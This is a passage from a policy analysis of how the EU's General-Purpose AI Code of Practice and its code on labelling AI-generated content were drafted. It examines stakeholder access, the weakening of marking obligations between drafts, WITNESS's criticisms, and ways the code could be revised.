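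The absence of official company workshops also does not prove that all participants had equal access. In the next draft, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) thanked people for comments made through the survey and in five meetings in January. They also mentioned "additional feedback from other stakeholders", which they had tried to examine in the time available, but did not say who these stakeholders were or how the feedback had reached them. Informal contacts are unavoidable, and these may have been proper. But the private meetings of June 2025 did not appear in the official timetable either, and outsiders learned of them from a journalist.

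Nor did sharing the same workshops stop the text from becoming easier on companies. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the Commission advertised "more flexibility for the signatories" and a lighter compliance burden. A comparison of the two drafts supports this description:

- The first draft required companies to keep fingerprints or logs of generated content where other marks were inadequate. The second made this optional.
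- In the first, companies that supply models to other providers had to build marking into the model. In the second, the drafters only encouraged them to do so.
- The drafters deleted a scheme for distinguishing AI-generated from AI-assisted content.

They explained that some elements of the earlier draft went beyond the Act, a reason the chairs of the General-Purpose AI Code had also given. Not every change favoured companies. The second draft required at least two layers of machine-readable marking for each output, where the first had said "multiple". It also let companies rely on an outside supplier's marking tool only if the supplier had signed up to the relevant section and shown the authorities that the tool met its requirements.

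WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, is a useful observer because it followed the drafting of both codes. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it welcomed the final General-Purpose AI Code as more balanced than the drafts but criticised the "closed-doors process conducted with industry". WITNESS sat in the working group for the labelling code, and its published comments on the second draft contain no complaint about access.

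WITNESS had serious objections to the text. It warned against dropping the marking measure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because people who use them to spread disinformation would then face no obstacle. It also found that the drafters wanted companies to label content as AI-generated or AI-manipulated but had deleted the scheme for deciding which label applied, so the same video could carry different labels on different platforms. In 2025 WITNESS had complained about drafting behind closed doors, but a year later its comments were about marking and labelling. It may still have had criticisms of the procedure that it left out because this was a submission on the draft.

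The last round of meetings, in spring 2026, also brought industry together with civil society and academics, so this time each side could hear what the other told the drafters. Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* reports that industry participants worried about costs and feasibility, while civil society and academics called for stronger safeguards.

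Participants in the labelling code had until 30 March to comment in writing, and the Commission published the final text on 10 June. In the ten weeks between, they again depended on the drafters to decide what to keep. Given the early previews of 2025, the code would be a better precedent if the AI Office had committed to giving any pre-publication text to all participants at the same time.

### How the General-Purpose AI Code might be revised

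A revision of the General-Purpose AI Code would be the most direct test of the AI Office's method. In September 2026, the Commission's page still offered the three chapters from July 2025 and announced no revision. Signatories heard an update on "ongoing initiatives" related to the Code at the July taskforce meeting, but CADE gives no further detail.

It is unclear who could correct a mistake in the Code. When a member of the European Parliament complained about its treatment of energy data, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. When the European Ombudsman opened the inquiry, it asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual elements. The Commission's position protects the independence of the experts who wrote the text, but it also leaves a participant who finds a flaw with nobody to report it to, because those experts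 have finished their work and the taskforce is for signatories.

The AI Office has promised to review the labelling code at least every two years and says it may propose a "streamlined process" for updates. That would suit a technical correction, such as replacing an obsolete watermarking method, but it could mean that fewer people take part when an update involves a disputed question, such as whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

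WITNESS wants the AI Office to update the three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code separately, almost as three codes, and says other civil society groups and academics agree. This seems sensible, because different experts wrote the chapters and a company can already sign one without the others, as xAI did. Meetings would be smaller, and authors' federations could work on copyright without waiting for a dispute about pathogens to end. But the Commission insists on judging the Code as a whole, which could make separate updates difficult. Three timetables would also burden organisations that care about more than one chapter, and large companies would manage them most easily.

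WITNESS also wants civil society and academics to take part in the updates, and wants closed work with industry to end. MediaLaws has proposed open drafting, in which participants could follow the text as it changes. This would end privileged previews, but it would also let lobbyists contest every sentence as soon as the drafters wrote it, and companies have more people to do this. Publishing new versions to everyone at once, at a few fixed points, would bring most of the benefit with less of this risk.

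The labelling code suggests a better rule than banning all company meetings, which would go too far. Workshops on feasibility should bring companies and other stakeholders together by default. If a company needs privacy to explain a trade secret, the drafters can meet it alone and publish a summary of its argument.

The fixed rules of procedure that Martin Ebers calls for would make such arrangements harder to abandon under pressure. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that academics and civil society may join the committees that write Europe's AI standards, but few do, often because they lack the resources or do not know that they can. An authors' federation with one policy officer would similarly struggle to take part in a series of workshops, even if all stakeholders had equal access. Paying small organisations for their time would probably help them more than inviting them to more workshops.
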